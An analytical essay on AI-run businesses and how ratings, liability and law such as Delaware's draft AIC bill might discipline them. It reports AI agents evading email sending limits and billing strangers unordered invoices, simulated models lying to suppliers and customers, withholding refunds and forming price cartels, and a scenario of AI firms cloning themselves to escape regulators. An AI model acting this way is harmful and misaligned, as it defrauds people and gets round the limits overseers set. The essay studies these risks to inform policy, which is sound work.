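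These checks can be small. If 10% of a firm's recorded approvals were fake and an auditor could recognize a fake on inspection, a random sample of 30 would include at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Recognizing a fake is harder, because the auditor would have to interview the approver, compare the approval with other records, or plant errors to see whether the approver catches them.

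### How firms could game the score

A firm that wants to look less autonomous can add human decisions that don't matter. Suppose agents make 970 of its 1,000 decisions. If the owner hires someone to make 970 additional trivial choices, such as the color of each parcel label, the agents' share falls from 97% to 49% (970 ÷ 1,970), even though agents still make the same 970 decisions. Publishing separate shares for payments, hiring, refunds and other areas would make this harder, and planted errors would show whether the person thinks before clicking.

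A firm could also lower its reported share of agent decisions by moving some of them to a subsidiary. If agents made 970 of a firm's 1,000 decisions and it transferred 900 of those to a second company, it would be left with 70 by agents and 30 by people, and could report 70% instead of 97%. Raters can prevent this by scoring all companies under the same owner together. Outside contractors are harder to cover, because one contractor may serve hundreds of firms and refuse to open its records to each of them. It could instead have a single audit that all its clients cite. If it refused the audit, its clients would have to report the decisions it makes for them as "unknown".

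Firms might also behave well only while somebody is watching. In Gujarat, factories knew in advance when auditors would visit and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. An autonomous business could put its best reviewer on duty for audit week. Unannounced checks and a full year of logs would reveal much of this behavior.

A firm that wants to exaggerate its autonomy could instead let agents make thousands of trivial choices, or describe work by hidden contractors as automated. An auditor should therefore check whether a firm has overstated or understated its autonomy.

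Changing the test regularly would make it harder to game but would also make it hard to tell whether a firm had improved. The Transparency Index kept only nine indicators unchanged in 2025, so its headline scores are a poor guide to the trend. An autonomy profile could keep a few core lines the same every year and vary the planted errors and surprise checks. Firms would then know what they had to do well without knowing which payment the auditor would use to test them.

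## Where would market discipline fail?

Even an accurate score disciplines a firm only through people who can withhold something from it, such as purchases, credit or investment. An autonomous business can also harm people who have nothing to withhold because they never chose to deal with it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

### Invoices for strangers

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that did this kind of harm. The lab gave seven models $300 each, along with an unlocked computer, a bank account, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe, and told them, "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Over 72 hours the agents sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers $12,431. They attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers, and their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself.

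Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent nearly all of the invoices. It set up CodeProbe, a service that audits publicly available code, and emailed free reports to the code's owners. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription from a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that provider temporarily blocked it. It also used Stripe to send strangers 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, for work they had not ordered. Stripe emails invoices on a seller's behalf, and those emails didn't count toward the agent's limits. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action".

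Grok 4.5 started a résumé-rewriting service and collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News, a technology forum. Some recipients replied "stop spamming me", and one complained on the forum of getting about three emails a day.

None of these people had bought anything, so they had no purchases to withdraw. Their complaints worked only because staff at Bottleneck Labs read them, halted the two agents and voided the invoices. Market pressure keeps a firm honest by threatening its future profit, so it would not have stopped CodeProbe, which had no sales to lose.

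An autonomy score wouldn't have helped either. An agent running on a model called Muse was idle for more than 40 hours straight, and one running on Qwen billed strangers for $12,350, yet both would have scored close to 100%.

The experiment is weak evidence about how often this would happen in an ordinary business. Each model had one agent and one run, so the results can't show that Qwen is worse than the others. The instruction also set no limits, and few owners would give an agent an unlocked computer without rules. A policy engine like Skyfall's could have required approval for every invoice to a new customer.

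Customers and investors sometimes punish a firm for harming other people, which is the best reply to the problem of externalities. Share prices fell, for example, when the Toxics Release Inventory first listed companies' pollution. But such punishment depends on the firm having customers or investors who hear about the harm and object to it.

Market discipline would fail where customers benefit from the harm a business does. An article from IMD, a Swiss business school, describes American apps on which nurses bid for hospital shifts and low bidders get the work. If an AI agent ran such an app and drove down nurses' pay, its customers, the hospitals, would save money. Hospitals that chose between apps on price would favor the one that paid nurses least.

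### Firms with little to lose

Outsiders can sue, but a court can't collect money a firm doesn't have. A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a firm takes too little care, because it ignores harm beyond what it could be made to pay for.

Suppose an AI-run shop sells cleaning chemicals and has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. A safeguard costing $20,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%, preventing $40,000 of expected harm a year (4% × $1 million), so the shop ought to buy it. But if the shop has only $100,000 to pay damages, the safeguard saves it just $4,000 a year in expected damages (4% × $100,000), and the shop makes more money without the safeguard.

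Reputation narrows this gap but doesn't close it. If the shop also expected $200,000 of future profit and would lose all of it after an accident, it would have $300,000 at stake. The safeguard would then be worth $12,000 to the shop, which is still less than it costs. The shop would need at least $500,000 at stake for the safeguard to be worth its cost.

Autonomous businesses could easily have this problem. The Stockholm café started with a little over $21,000, and an online business may own almost nothing except its bank balance, which the owner can withdraw. Yet its agents can contact thousands of people a week.

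Shavell found that judgment-proof firms also have less reason to buy insurance, the obvious remedy, since they would be paying to cover liability they could otherwise escape. Another remedy is to put a person's own money behind the firm. A bill in Argentina would require a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the promoter can pay no more than they own, so a firm could get around much of this requirement by finding one with no savings.

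### A new name for $500

A firm that can change its name cheaply has even less to lose. The firm in the earlier example had $200,000 of future profit to protect and could gain $50,000 by cheating. If its owner can open an identical firm for $500 and misses only one month's margin of $2,000, being caught costs $2,500, so cheating pays even if discovery is certain.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled a repeated game in which players can freely return under a new name. Cooperation can survive if established players treat all newcomers badly for a while, so that players lose something by starting again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better when players can change names freely. The social cost is that honest newcomers are treated badly too.

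With the figures above, the dues would have to be very high. If a new firm earned nothing until customers trusted it, winning that trust would have to take about 29 months for restarting to cost more than $50,000. Many honest firms would close before customers trusted them.

A deposit would be less wasteful, because an honest firm gets it back. If discovery were certain, a deposit of $47,500 would cover the gap between the $2,500 and the $50,000. If only half of cheats were caught, the deposit would have to be $97,500, nearly all of Luna's starting budget. If capital costs 1% a month, even the smaller deposit would cost a small firm $475 a month, almost a quarter of its margin.

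It is also hard to know how large a deposit should be. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), a proposal for verifying people, companies and machines, would let a machine operate without an off switch only if its behavior is permanently fixed. This limits the harm it could do, so someone can set aside enough money in advance to cover it. The harm an agent could do has no such fixed limit if it writes its own emails and finds its own customers.

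Verified identity would more directly address how easily a business can take a new name. Friedman and Resnick suggested that an intermediary could give each person a single identifier for a given market without revealing who they are. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes something similar for agents, a type of company called an "A-corp" that AI would run and people would ultimately own. An A-corp's actions would be traceable to particular human owners, whatever mixture of models and subagents carried them out.

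If a rating followed the owner, they could no longer erase a bad record with a new company name and would again have a reputation to lose. This is probably the best of the remedies, because it places little burden on honest owners. An owner could still evade it by using a cousin's identity, and it wouldn't deter an owner who plans to cheat only once.

### Companies that copy themselves

Restarting a firm takes its owner some effort, but software could do it thousands of times. *Human Indignity* (2018) described how one AI-controlled company could create a second that does an illegal job and then ceases to exist, letting the first avoid responsibility.

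*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) extends this worry to networks of "machine corporations", companies run entirely by AI. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of them register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one company, the group files court challenges, moves that company's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person operates many fake identities online.

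Fines would do little to deter such a group. Suppose a scam earns $300,000 and carries a 20% chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $200,000, so the scam is still profitable on average. If the company has moved its assets and regulators can collect only a tenth of the fine, the expected cost falls to $20,000. A human manager running the same scam would also risk prison, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that "you cannot put an AI system in jail".

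Ratings would be just as easy to evade. Customers who see one company's bad score would learn nothing about its 999 sister companies. These companies could also post glowing reviews of each other.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that governments can dissolve the companies they create. That works well against a single company but less well against a thousand, especially if the government that registered them has little interest in dissolving them. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable person with real control over it, but they acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person.

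Banks' ownership checks are a better reason to doubt the scenario. Copying software costs almost nothing, but each new company needs a bank account before it can take customers' money, and banks generally have to check who owns a business. Opening a thousand accounts under false owners is much harder than registering a thousand names. The danger would be greater if the companies could work entirely in cryptocurrency or all use one careless bank. The scenario is hypothetical for now, and Andon Labs and Skyfall both operate openly under their own names.

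### Would an AI manager protect its reputation?

Even a firm with plenty to lose will behave well only if whoever runs it considers that potential loss. Some evidence on how AI managers behave comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI, the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Models are scored only on their average bank balance at the end of the year over five runs.

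Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with about $8,017. Inc. quotes Andon Labs' list of the model's conduct, which includes lying to suppliers about exclusivity and "lying to customers about refunds". The unofficial site Claude World quotes the model's review of its year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had "saved hundreds of dollars". The quoted passage doesn't mention whether this lost the business any customers. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the model had much better ways to make money than withholding refunds.

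Later models' conduct did not steadily improve. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8, although the model still joined price cartels, less often than its predecessors. It also earned less. But Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182 in a competitive version of the test. It invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

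These results suggest a problem with competition between models. An owner who picked a model by its profits, without reading its emails to customers, would have passed over Opus 4.8, the model that behaved best. Its lower earnings may have had nothing to do with its honesty.

The simulation can't show whether a model would protect a reputation that mattered. Scoring stops at the end of the simulated year, so a model gains nothing by keeping customers happy in the last week. If simulated customers keep buying after a refused refund, refusing is the profitable choice. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, in which case lying to a simulated supplier may be closer to bluffing in a game than to fraud.

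Results from real vending machines have been different. The first agent to run Anthropic's office shop was far too generous. Anthropic reported that it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. A year after the experiment began, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. However, the agent was under unusual scrutiny because its customers worked at an AI company and could complain to its makers in person.

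Vending-Bench is good evidence that models can find these tactics when money is their only goal, and the invoices from CodeProbe show that a model can also do so with real people. Neither shows how often an agent with sensible instructions would do the same. An owner could tell the agent to pay every valid refund and measure its success partly by how many customers return. This would probably prevent much of the misconduct, but an owner who cares only about this month's profit has no reason to do it.

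### Customers who cannot leave

Customers can punish a bad firm only if a better one is available. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. If every shop on a street agrees to charge at least $3 for water, a customer who leaves one will still pay at least $3 at the next, even if all the shops have excellent scores for human review of refunds.

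Cartels often collapse because each member wants to undercut the others. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the same contest. The models' dishonesty toward each other lowered prices for customers, but nobody should rely on it, because models that learn to keep their promises to customers may also get better at keeping price-fixing agreements.

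Some customers are stuck because leaving is expensive. Suppose an agent that manages apartments adds an unjustified fee of $50 a month. A tenant who would have to spend $3,000 to move would need five years to recover that cost in avoided fees, so most tenants will pay.

A score could still help people before they sign a lease, and a landlord always needs some new tenants. But the landlord may lose less from a bad score than it gains from the fee. If 20 of 100 apartments come up for rent and a bad score leaves three empty at $1,000 a month, the landlord loses $3,000 but collects $4,000 in fees from the other 80. Discipline would work only if new tenants were more alert to scores or existing ones could move more cheaply.

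Some people never get to choose the firm that serves them. A family whose city hires an AI-run firm to process housing benefits can't take its application to a competitor. The city can replace the firm, so the family depends on whether officials read the score and care about what it shows.

### Many firms, one model

Faults in a shared model are a problem for customers as well as insurers. Suppose eight of a town's ten online pharmacies use the same model, and an update causes all eight to give wrong advice about doses. A customer who leaves one of them and picks another pharmacy at random has a 78% chance (7 ÷ 9) of choosing one with the same fault. Each of the eight also has less to fear from the failure than if it had failed alone, because most of its competitors have failed too.

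If each firm's profile named its model, a customer could keep an account with one of the other two pharmacies, and a large buyer could require its main and backup suppliers to use different models.

Different models can also make the same mistake. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, both turned to Stripe invoices after reaching their email limits. They had the same instruction and tools, which may explain the similarity. Still, two agents with different models may be less independent than two people.

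Some failures arise from interactions between firms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents that one organization governs, agents from several organizations that have agreed on rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each successive setting, more of the controls are beyond the reach of the organization that deployed the agents. Autonomous businesses that trade with strangers' agents are often in the last setting. For example, two well-supervised firms could have pricing agents that each raise prices whenever the other does. An inspector might find nothing wrong at either firm, so someone would have to study the whole market to notice the problem.

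### Harm that arrives before the rating

Agents can do a lot of damage before anyone updates a score. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment sent an average of 39 emails an hour. At that rate they would send about 84,000 in the 90 days between quarterly ratings.

Ratings could update faster if a public register lowered a firm's score as soon as complaints rose sharply, roughly as online reviews already do. But a competitor's agents could then file a thousand false complaints in an afternoon. Checking complaints before they affect the score would protect honest firms but bring back some of the delay.

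Email and payment companies are the best defense against fast harm because they can cut off a firm within minutes, while the people who receive its spam have no service to withhold. These companies also have their own reasons to act, since spam makes it harder for an email provider to deliver its other customers' messages, and disputed charges cost a payment company money.

In the experiment, each company used this defense separately, so Qwen's agent could move on to the next. If the providers had shared a warning about the account, Stripe could have refused the invoices. Sharing warnings would require the companies to recognize the same firm under different accounts, which again depends on verified identity. One mistaken block could also shut an honest firm out of every service at once, so firms would need a quick way to appeal.

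Providers are also unlikely to notice harm that doesn't cost them anything. Mona's false emails to city regulators would have looked like normal mail, and no payment company loses money when Luna doesn't tell a job applicant that it is an AI.

For spam and false invoices, a limit on new accounts would be more reliable than a rating, because it works before anyone has complained. The 50 CodeProbe invoices averaged $247. If Stripe had let a new business bill only five strangers in its first month, the invoices would have totaled about $1,235 instead of $12,350. An honest new business would grow a little more slowly, but it could raise the limit by showing that its first customers had ordered something.

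## What would the law have to supply?

A payment company like Stripe can limit a new business's invoices whenever it likes, but only the law can make an owner pay for damage the business can't afford to cover, or stop the owner from reopening under a new name with another provider. Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, has drafted a bill that would test some of the necessary powers on businesses run by AI.

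### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a bill dated June 2, would let an AI agent manage a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), during a supervised trial. The bill grew out of a 2025 resolution of the state legislature. After the resolution, a subcommittee began work on rules for testing agents in corporate governance (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025).

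No AIC exists yet. As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft bill, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expects a legislator to introduce it in 2027. It would need three-fifths of the votes in each house because it imposes a tax.

Only an organization formed under Delaware law could apply to the trial. A solo founder would first have to set up an entity such as a limited liability company (LLC) and apply through it. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, and one AIC could not own another.

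The agent would run the company without routine human supervision. It could sign contracts, manage property and pursue any lawful business except banking, as long as it kept to a written statement of purpose. The owner would choose the agent, sign official filings and be able to shut it off. If the company lost its agent, the owner would have to run the company and appoint a new agent within 30 days. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but the draft would let only the owner start a lawsuit in the company's name.

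A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, would decide who could take part. Applicants would have to describe the risks to the public and to their business partners. The committee could exempt a company from particular state rules if the agency in charge of those rules agreed, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. Each test could last up to 24 months, but officials could suspend it or order the company dissolved.

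### Who would pay for the damage

An AIC would protect its owner from most of the company's debts, as an ordinary LLC does. The owner would still be liable for using the company to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or for allowing it to do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

The company itself would have trouble arguing that software has no intentions, because courts would presume that an agent knew any fact it held and intended any consequence a prudent person would have foreseen. If the Stockholm café were an AIC, it could not easily dismiss the emails Mona sent in two employees' names as a glitch.

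In return for this protection, the owner would have to keep the company "adequately capitalized". Among other things, its assets would have to exceed its debts plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. Suppose the minimum is $50,000. A company with $120,000 in assets and $60,000 in debts passes, since it needs more than $110,000 in assets. If a customer then brings a $20,000 claim that counts in full as a debt, the company needs more than $130,000, and its owner has to add just over $10,000.

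The draft is unclear about who would pay if this company caused $1 million of harm. One provision protects the owner from the company's debts, but another requires the owner to add whatever is needed to keep the company adequately capitalized, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, the second provision could make the owner pay the whole $1 million. If courts gave priority to the first, the victims would have to share $120,000 with the other creditors.

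An owner with a duty to pay may still lack the money, because it could be an LLC with few assets besides the AIC. The owner would have to prove that it had enough capital when it applied, but after that only the AIC would be tested. Restricted cash doesn't count toward the required minimum, so the agent could spend the money before a victim claimed it. Insurance would be optional.

### What outsiders would see

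The public register would show the company's name, its owner, its purpose and a statement that an AI agent manages it. The name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for. The certificate could contain little beyond these details, so a firm couldn't use it to publish an autonomy score. If the owner was an LLC, the register might not show who owns the LLC, because Delaware doesn't require LLCs to name their owners when they form.

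Before dealing with a "counterparty", an AIC would have to provide its owner's contact details, its registration number, the end date of the test and instructions for making a complaint. It would also have to say that the state doesn't endorse it and that its owner has limited liability. The list doesn't cover which decisions the agent makes or whether anyone reviews them, although the committee could require more.

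The Delaware General Assembly draft allows testing only with counterparties, which it defines as organizations, excluding individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell beans to a restaurant chain but not a cup of coffee to a passerby. The drafters may not have intended this, since the notice must include where to take a consumer protection complaint. If they did, the trial would reveal little about how shoppers react to AI-run businesses. Otherwise, they need to fix the definition, because individuals currently have no right to the notice.

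The agent would have to record every action it took, and the owner would have to keep the records for at least two years after the test. State officials could inspect the records on request, but any they obtained would be exempt from public-records requests. If officials shared a complaint or the results of an investigation with another agency, the firm generally couldn't publish them, even if the investigation had cleared it. The committee would publish a final report on the trial, but customers would need information about particular firms while those firms were still trading.

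### The dispute over the shield

Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that agents will do business whatever legislators want, and that a ban would push that business offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A legal form, they say, would make an agent's conduct traceable and give victims something to sue. They also point out that earlier forms, including the modern corporation, were controversial before they became common.

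The argument for traceability is good, because a signed log and a named owner would help anyone trying to work out who was responsible. The warning that businesses would move offshore is weaker. Some would leave, but a café has to stay near its customers, and an online shop abroad still needs a bank or payment company willing to deal with it.

On October 26, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents about the plan and details of safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer argued that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harm, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. In a news release carried by Targeted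 News Service, the committee also complained of a "lack of transparency". The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

Others share Comer's worry. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the shield looked too generous and its supporters had not justified it well enough. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Jenkins also notes that Ann Lipton, another legal commentator, doubts the shield would work as intended.

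The usual reply, that the AIC offers nothing unusual, is largely right. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that, as with any LLC, the purpose is to keep owners from being automatically liable for the company's debts. The AIC is stricter in one respect, because it requires a minimum amount of capital and Delaware sets no general minimum for LLCs. But if an AIC has enough capital, its owner also gets an extra protection, because a victim can't hold the owner liable solely by arguing that the company was the owner's instrument or agent. Whether this is a fair exchange depends mostly on the minimum amount, which nobody has announced. Comer would have a strong case if it were $1,000, but few small firms would apply if it were $1 million.

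The log could also weaken the shield. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, asks whether the log might become the evidence that defeats it. If the log showed that an agent had worked outside its stated purpose for months, a court might well decide that the owner should have known. That would hurt the owner but help victims, and the risk would give owners a reason to read the log.

A further objection is that the official who would run the trial set out the plan together with the founder of a firm helping to build it (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The state also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit". But the immediate sums would be small. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so even 10,000 would bring in only $10 million.

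None of this would stop anyone from running an autonomous business through an ordinary company, as Andon Labs already does. Government Technology reports that Patibanda-Sanchez thought an agent probably couldn't set up an LLC by itself, because of the "human touches" in current rules. But a person can set up the LLC and then leave the decisions to an agent. A firm that dislikes the AIC's logs and capital rules could do that, and safeguards that exist only inside the trial wouldn't cover it.

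### An identity that lasts

A public register would help most with owners who escape a bad record by changing names. It could link each business to the people who own and control it, and keep the same number for those people when they close one firm and open another. Registering businesses this way would also avoid having to decide what counts as one agent, which a register of agents would require. *How to Count AIs* describes a group of 18 Claude models working alongside models from other companies, and asks whether they are one agent or many.

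To do this, Delaware's register would have to be extended to identify the human beings behind the owner's LLC and to cover all autonomous businesses, including those outside the trial. The register could then list upheld complaints under the owner's number.

A small firm would have to pass an identity check and pay a fee large enough to matter. If the Stockholm café opened 300 days a year and trade stayed at its November level, Delaware's $1,000 tax would come to more than 33 cents per purchase. The owner would also lose some privacy, though the register could show the public a number and give the owner's name only to courts and officials.

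### A duty to say who is in charge

Voluntary disclosure fails when customers assume that a silent firm has a human manager, because an autonomous business then benefits from staying silent. The law can end that advantage by requiring every autonomous business to disclose that an AI manages it.

Existing rules require only some of the disclosure needed. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that interviewed job applicants in Stockholm would have to disclose that it is an AI. But the rule doesn't cover how a firm is managed. A customer who orders from a barista is talking to a person, so the rule doesn't require the café to disclose that an agent chose the menu and sets the barista's hours.

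The United States has no general federal equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and some states have gone further:

- California prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase, a sale or a vote.
- Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to admit it when a consumer clearly asks.
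- Maine requires a notice when a chatbot might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human.
- Illinois requires employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal.

Luna told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. That would satisfy a rule like Utah's, but Utah's is for consumers. California's bot law, which applied where Luna was hiring, doesn't mention job applicants. Illinois's rule comes closest to what the applicants needed, but it concerns particular employment decisions and wouldn't require a business to tell suppliers or shoppers who runs it.

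A wider disclosure duty would need a clear threshold. Delaware's draft defines an AI agent as software that works "without routine human supervision or intervention". A firm could try to avoid that description by paying somebody to click "approve" every morning. It would be safer to require a short statement of facts, such as "An agent sets staff hours. A person reviews dismissals." Writing this costs almost nothing. The main cost is lost sales if customers leave because of the AI, even though the service is good. A compulsory rule would at least expose competing AI-run firms to the same risk, so none could win customers by hiding its use of AI.

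### Penalties for lying, and someone to check

Disclosure is useless if firms can lie without risk, so the law would have to penalize false claims heavily enough to make up for those that go undetected. If a false claim earns a firm $50,000 and officials catch one in four, the penalty must exceed $200,000 ($50,000 ÷ 0.25) to make lying unprofitable on average. Many small firms couldn't pay that, so the person who approved the claim may need to be liable as well.

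Under Delaware's draft, the person who signs a filing affirms its accuracy under penalty of perjury. Anyone who loses money by relying on false information in the filing can recover damages from the signer, the company or the owner, but only from those who knew it was false. Limiting liability to knowing falsehoods keeps an honest mistake from ruining a small firm. The presumption that an agent knows what it has stored also makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance when its log contradicts the filing. But the rule covers only official filings, which contain little about how the firm works. Ordinary consumer law would cover a sign in a shop window.

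Somebody also has to be able to discover the lie. A legal right of audit would deal with firms that refuse to show a rater their logs, and with raters who go easy on the firms that pay them. Delaware's draft would let officials demand records, but it gives independent auditors no such right and doesn't require officials to publish their findings on each firm. A better rule could keep the raw logs private, since they contain customers' details and trade secrets, and require that a few standard findings be published, such as how many planted errors the reviewer caught.

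A $3,000 annual audit would be too expensive for many small shops. If auditors instead audited a random tenth of them each year and split the cost among all of them, each would pay $300. The rest would still have a reason to keep accurate logs, because any of them could be picked the next year.

### An owner who can pay

The last two supports deal with firms that have too little to lose. The cleaning-chemical shop described earlier was such a firm, and for that reason it saved money by skipping a $20,000 safeguard. If the law let victims recover from an owner with $1 million, skipping the safeguard would cost the owner an expected $50,000 a year (5% of $1 million), compared with $30,000 with the safeguard ($20,000 plus 1% of $1 million).

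Personal liability costs a careful owner little in an ordinary year, but one accident could take the owner's house. That could deter cautious people with savings and leave the business to people with nothing to lose. Capping liability, for instance at ten times the firm's yearly sales, might help, although a firm with small sales can still cause a large accident. Liability could also extend to a parent company or major investor that controls the firm, since they are more likely to have money. Distance would lead many people with small claims to give up. Under Delaware's draft, a supplier in Ohio with an $800 dispute would have to bring it in Delaware's Court of Chancery. An online small-claims process would make the owner's liability easier to enforce.

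A bond sets money aside before anything goes wrong, so it protects strangers even if the owner disappears. If capital costs 1% a month, a $50,000 deposit would cost a firm $6,000 a year. The firm could instead buy a surety bond, in which a financial company promises to pay claims up to a limit and then recovers the money from the firm. At an illustrative fee of 3%, this would cost $1,500 a year. The surety company would also have a reason to examine the owner's finances and past firms before issuing the bond.

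Compulsory insurance can cover bigger losses than most firms could deposit. Technical.ly notes that businesses commonly require each other to carry liability insurance, so some autonomous firms will need it anyway. But a $5,500 premium would have used up nearly all the sales the Stockholm café had made by May. A legislature also can't require cover that no insurer will sell, and many insurers are considering excluding AI. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls the AIC arguably an entirely new challenge for insurers of company directors and officers. Requirements that rise with the possible damage would be fairer than one figure for every firm. A greeting card shop might need a $5,000 bond, and the chemical shop might need enough insurance to cover a serious accident.

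### Disclosure, liability or direct limits

People who accept these facts can still disagree about whether disclosure should replace direct rules. The argument for replacing them is that customers have different views of AI managers, and disclosure lets each customer choose. Disclosure also spares legislators from guessing what agents will be able to do next year, and it costs a small firm less than a license. This reasoning makes sense for the quality of a café's menu, since customers can judge it and go elsewhere. But disclosure does little for someone who gets a false invoice from a business they never dealt with.

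A second position backs disclosure with liability. Firms could try almost anything, but they would have to describe it truthfully and pay for any harm it caused. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's argument for the AIC is close to this, although their shield limits the liability. Liability lets people recover their losses even if they were never customers and so can't take their business elsewhere. It also lets the owner, who knows the business best, decide which precautions are worth the money. But courts are slow, and few people sue over small sums. If an agent overcharged 10,000 customers by $5 each, it would take $50,000, and no single customer would have a good reason to hire a lawyer. A public agency would have to act for them, or they would have to sue as a group.

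The third position is to limit directly what autonomous firms may do. Delaware already does this in places. An act that took effect in April 2026 bars AI agents from holding licenses as nurses or physicians, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and the AIC draft excludes banking but little else. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded "fair enough" but didn't think a company would do it. He is probably right, and other laws would still apply to the plant, but companies' caution is a poor substitute for a rule when one failure could be catastrophic.

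Direct limits work before anyone gets hurt and don't depend on customers, courts or the owner's savings. But they can be misguided, as when a ban on AI-run pharmacies might prevent some overdoses but close the only pharmacy a remote town could afford. Firms can also evade a limit by hiring a person to sign whatever the agent decides, and they may lobby to weaken it. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, warns against letting corporations undermine AI regulation.

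The three approaches suit different harms. If an AI-run pharmacy has an ugly website, disclosure and competition are enough. If it loses a parcel, it should refund the customer, and a bond can guarantee the payment. If it might send the wrong dose, no refund will undo the damage, and the law should require a pharmacist to check the prescription before the pharmacy ships the medicine.
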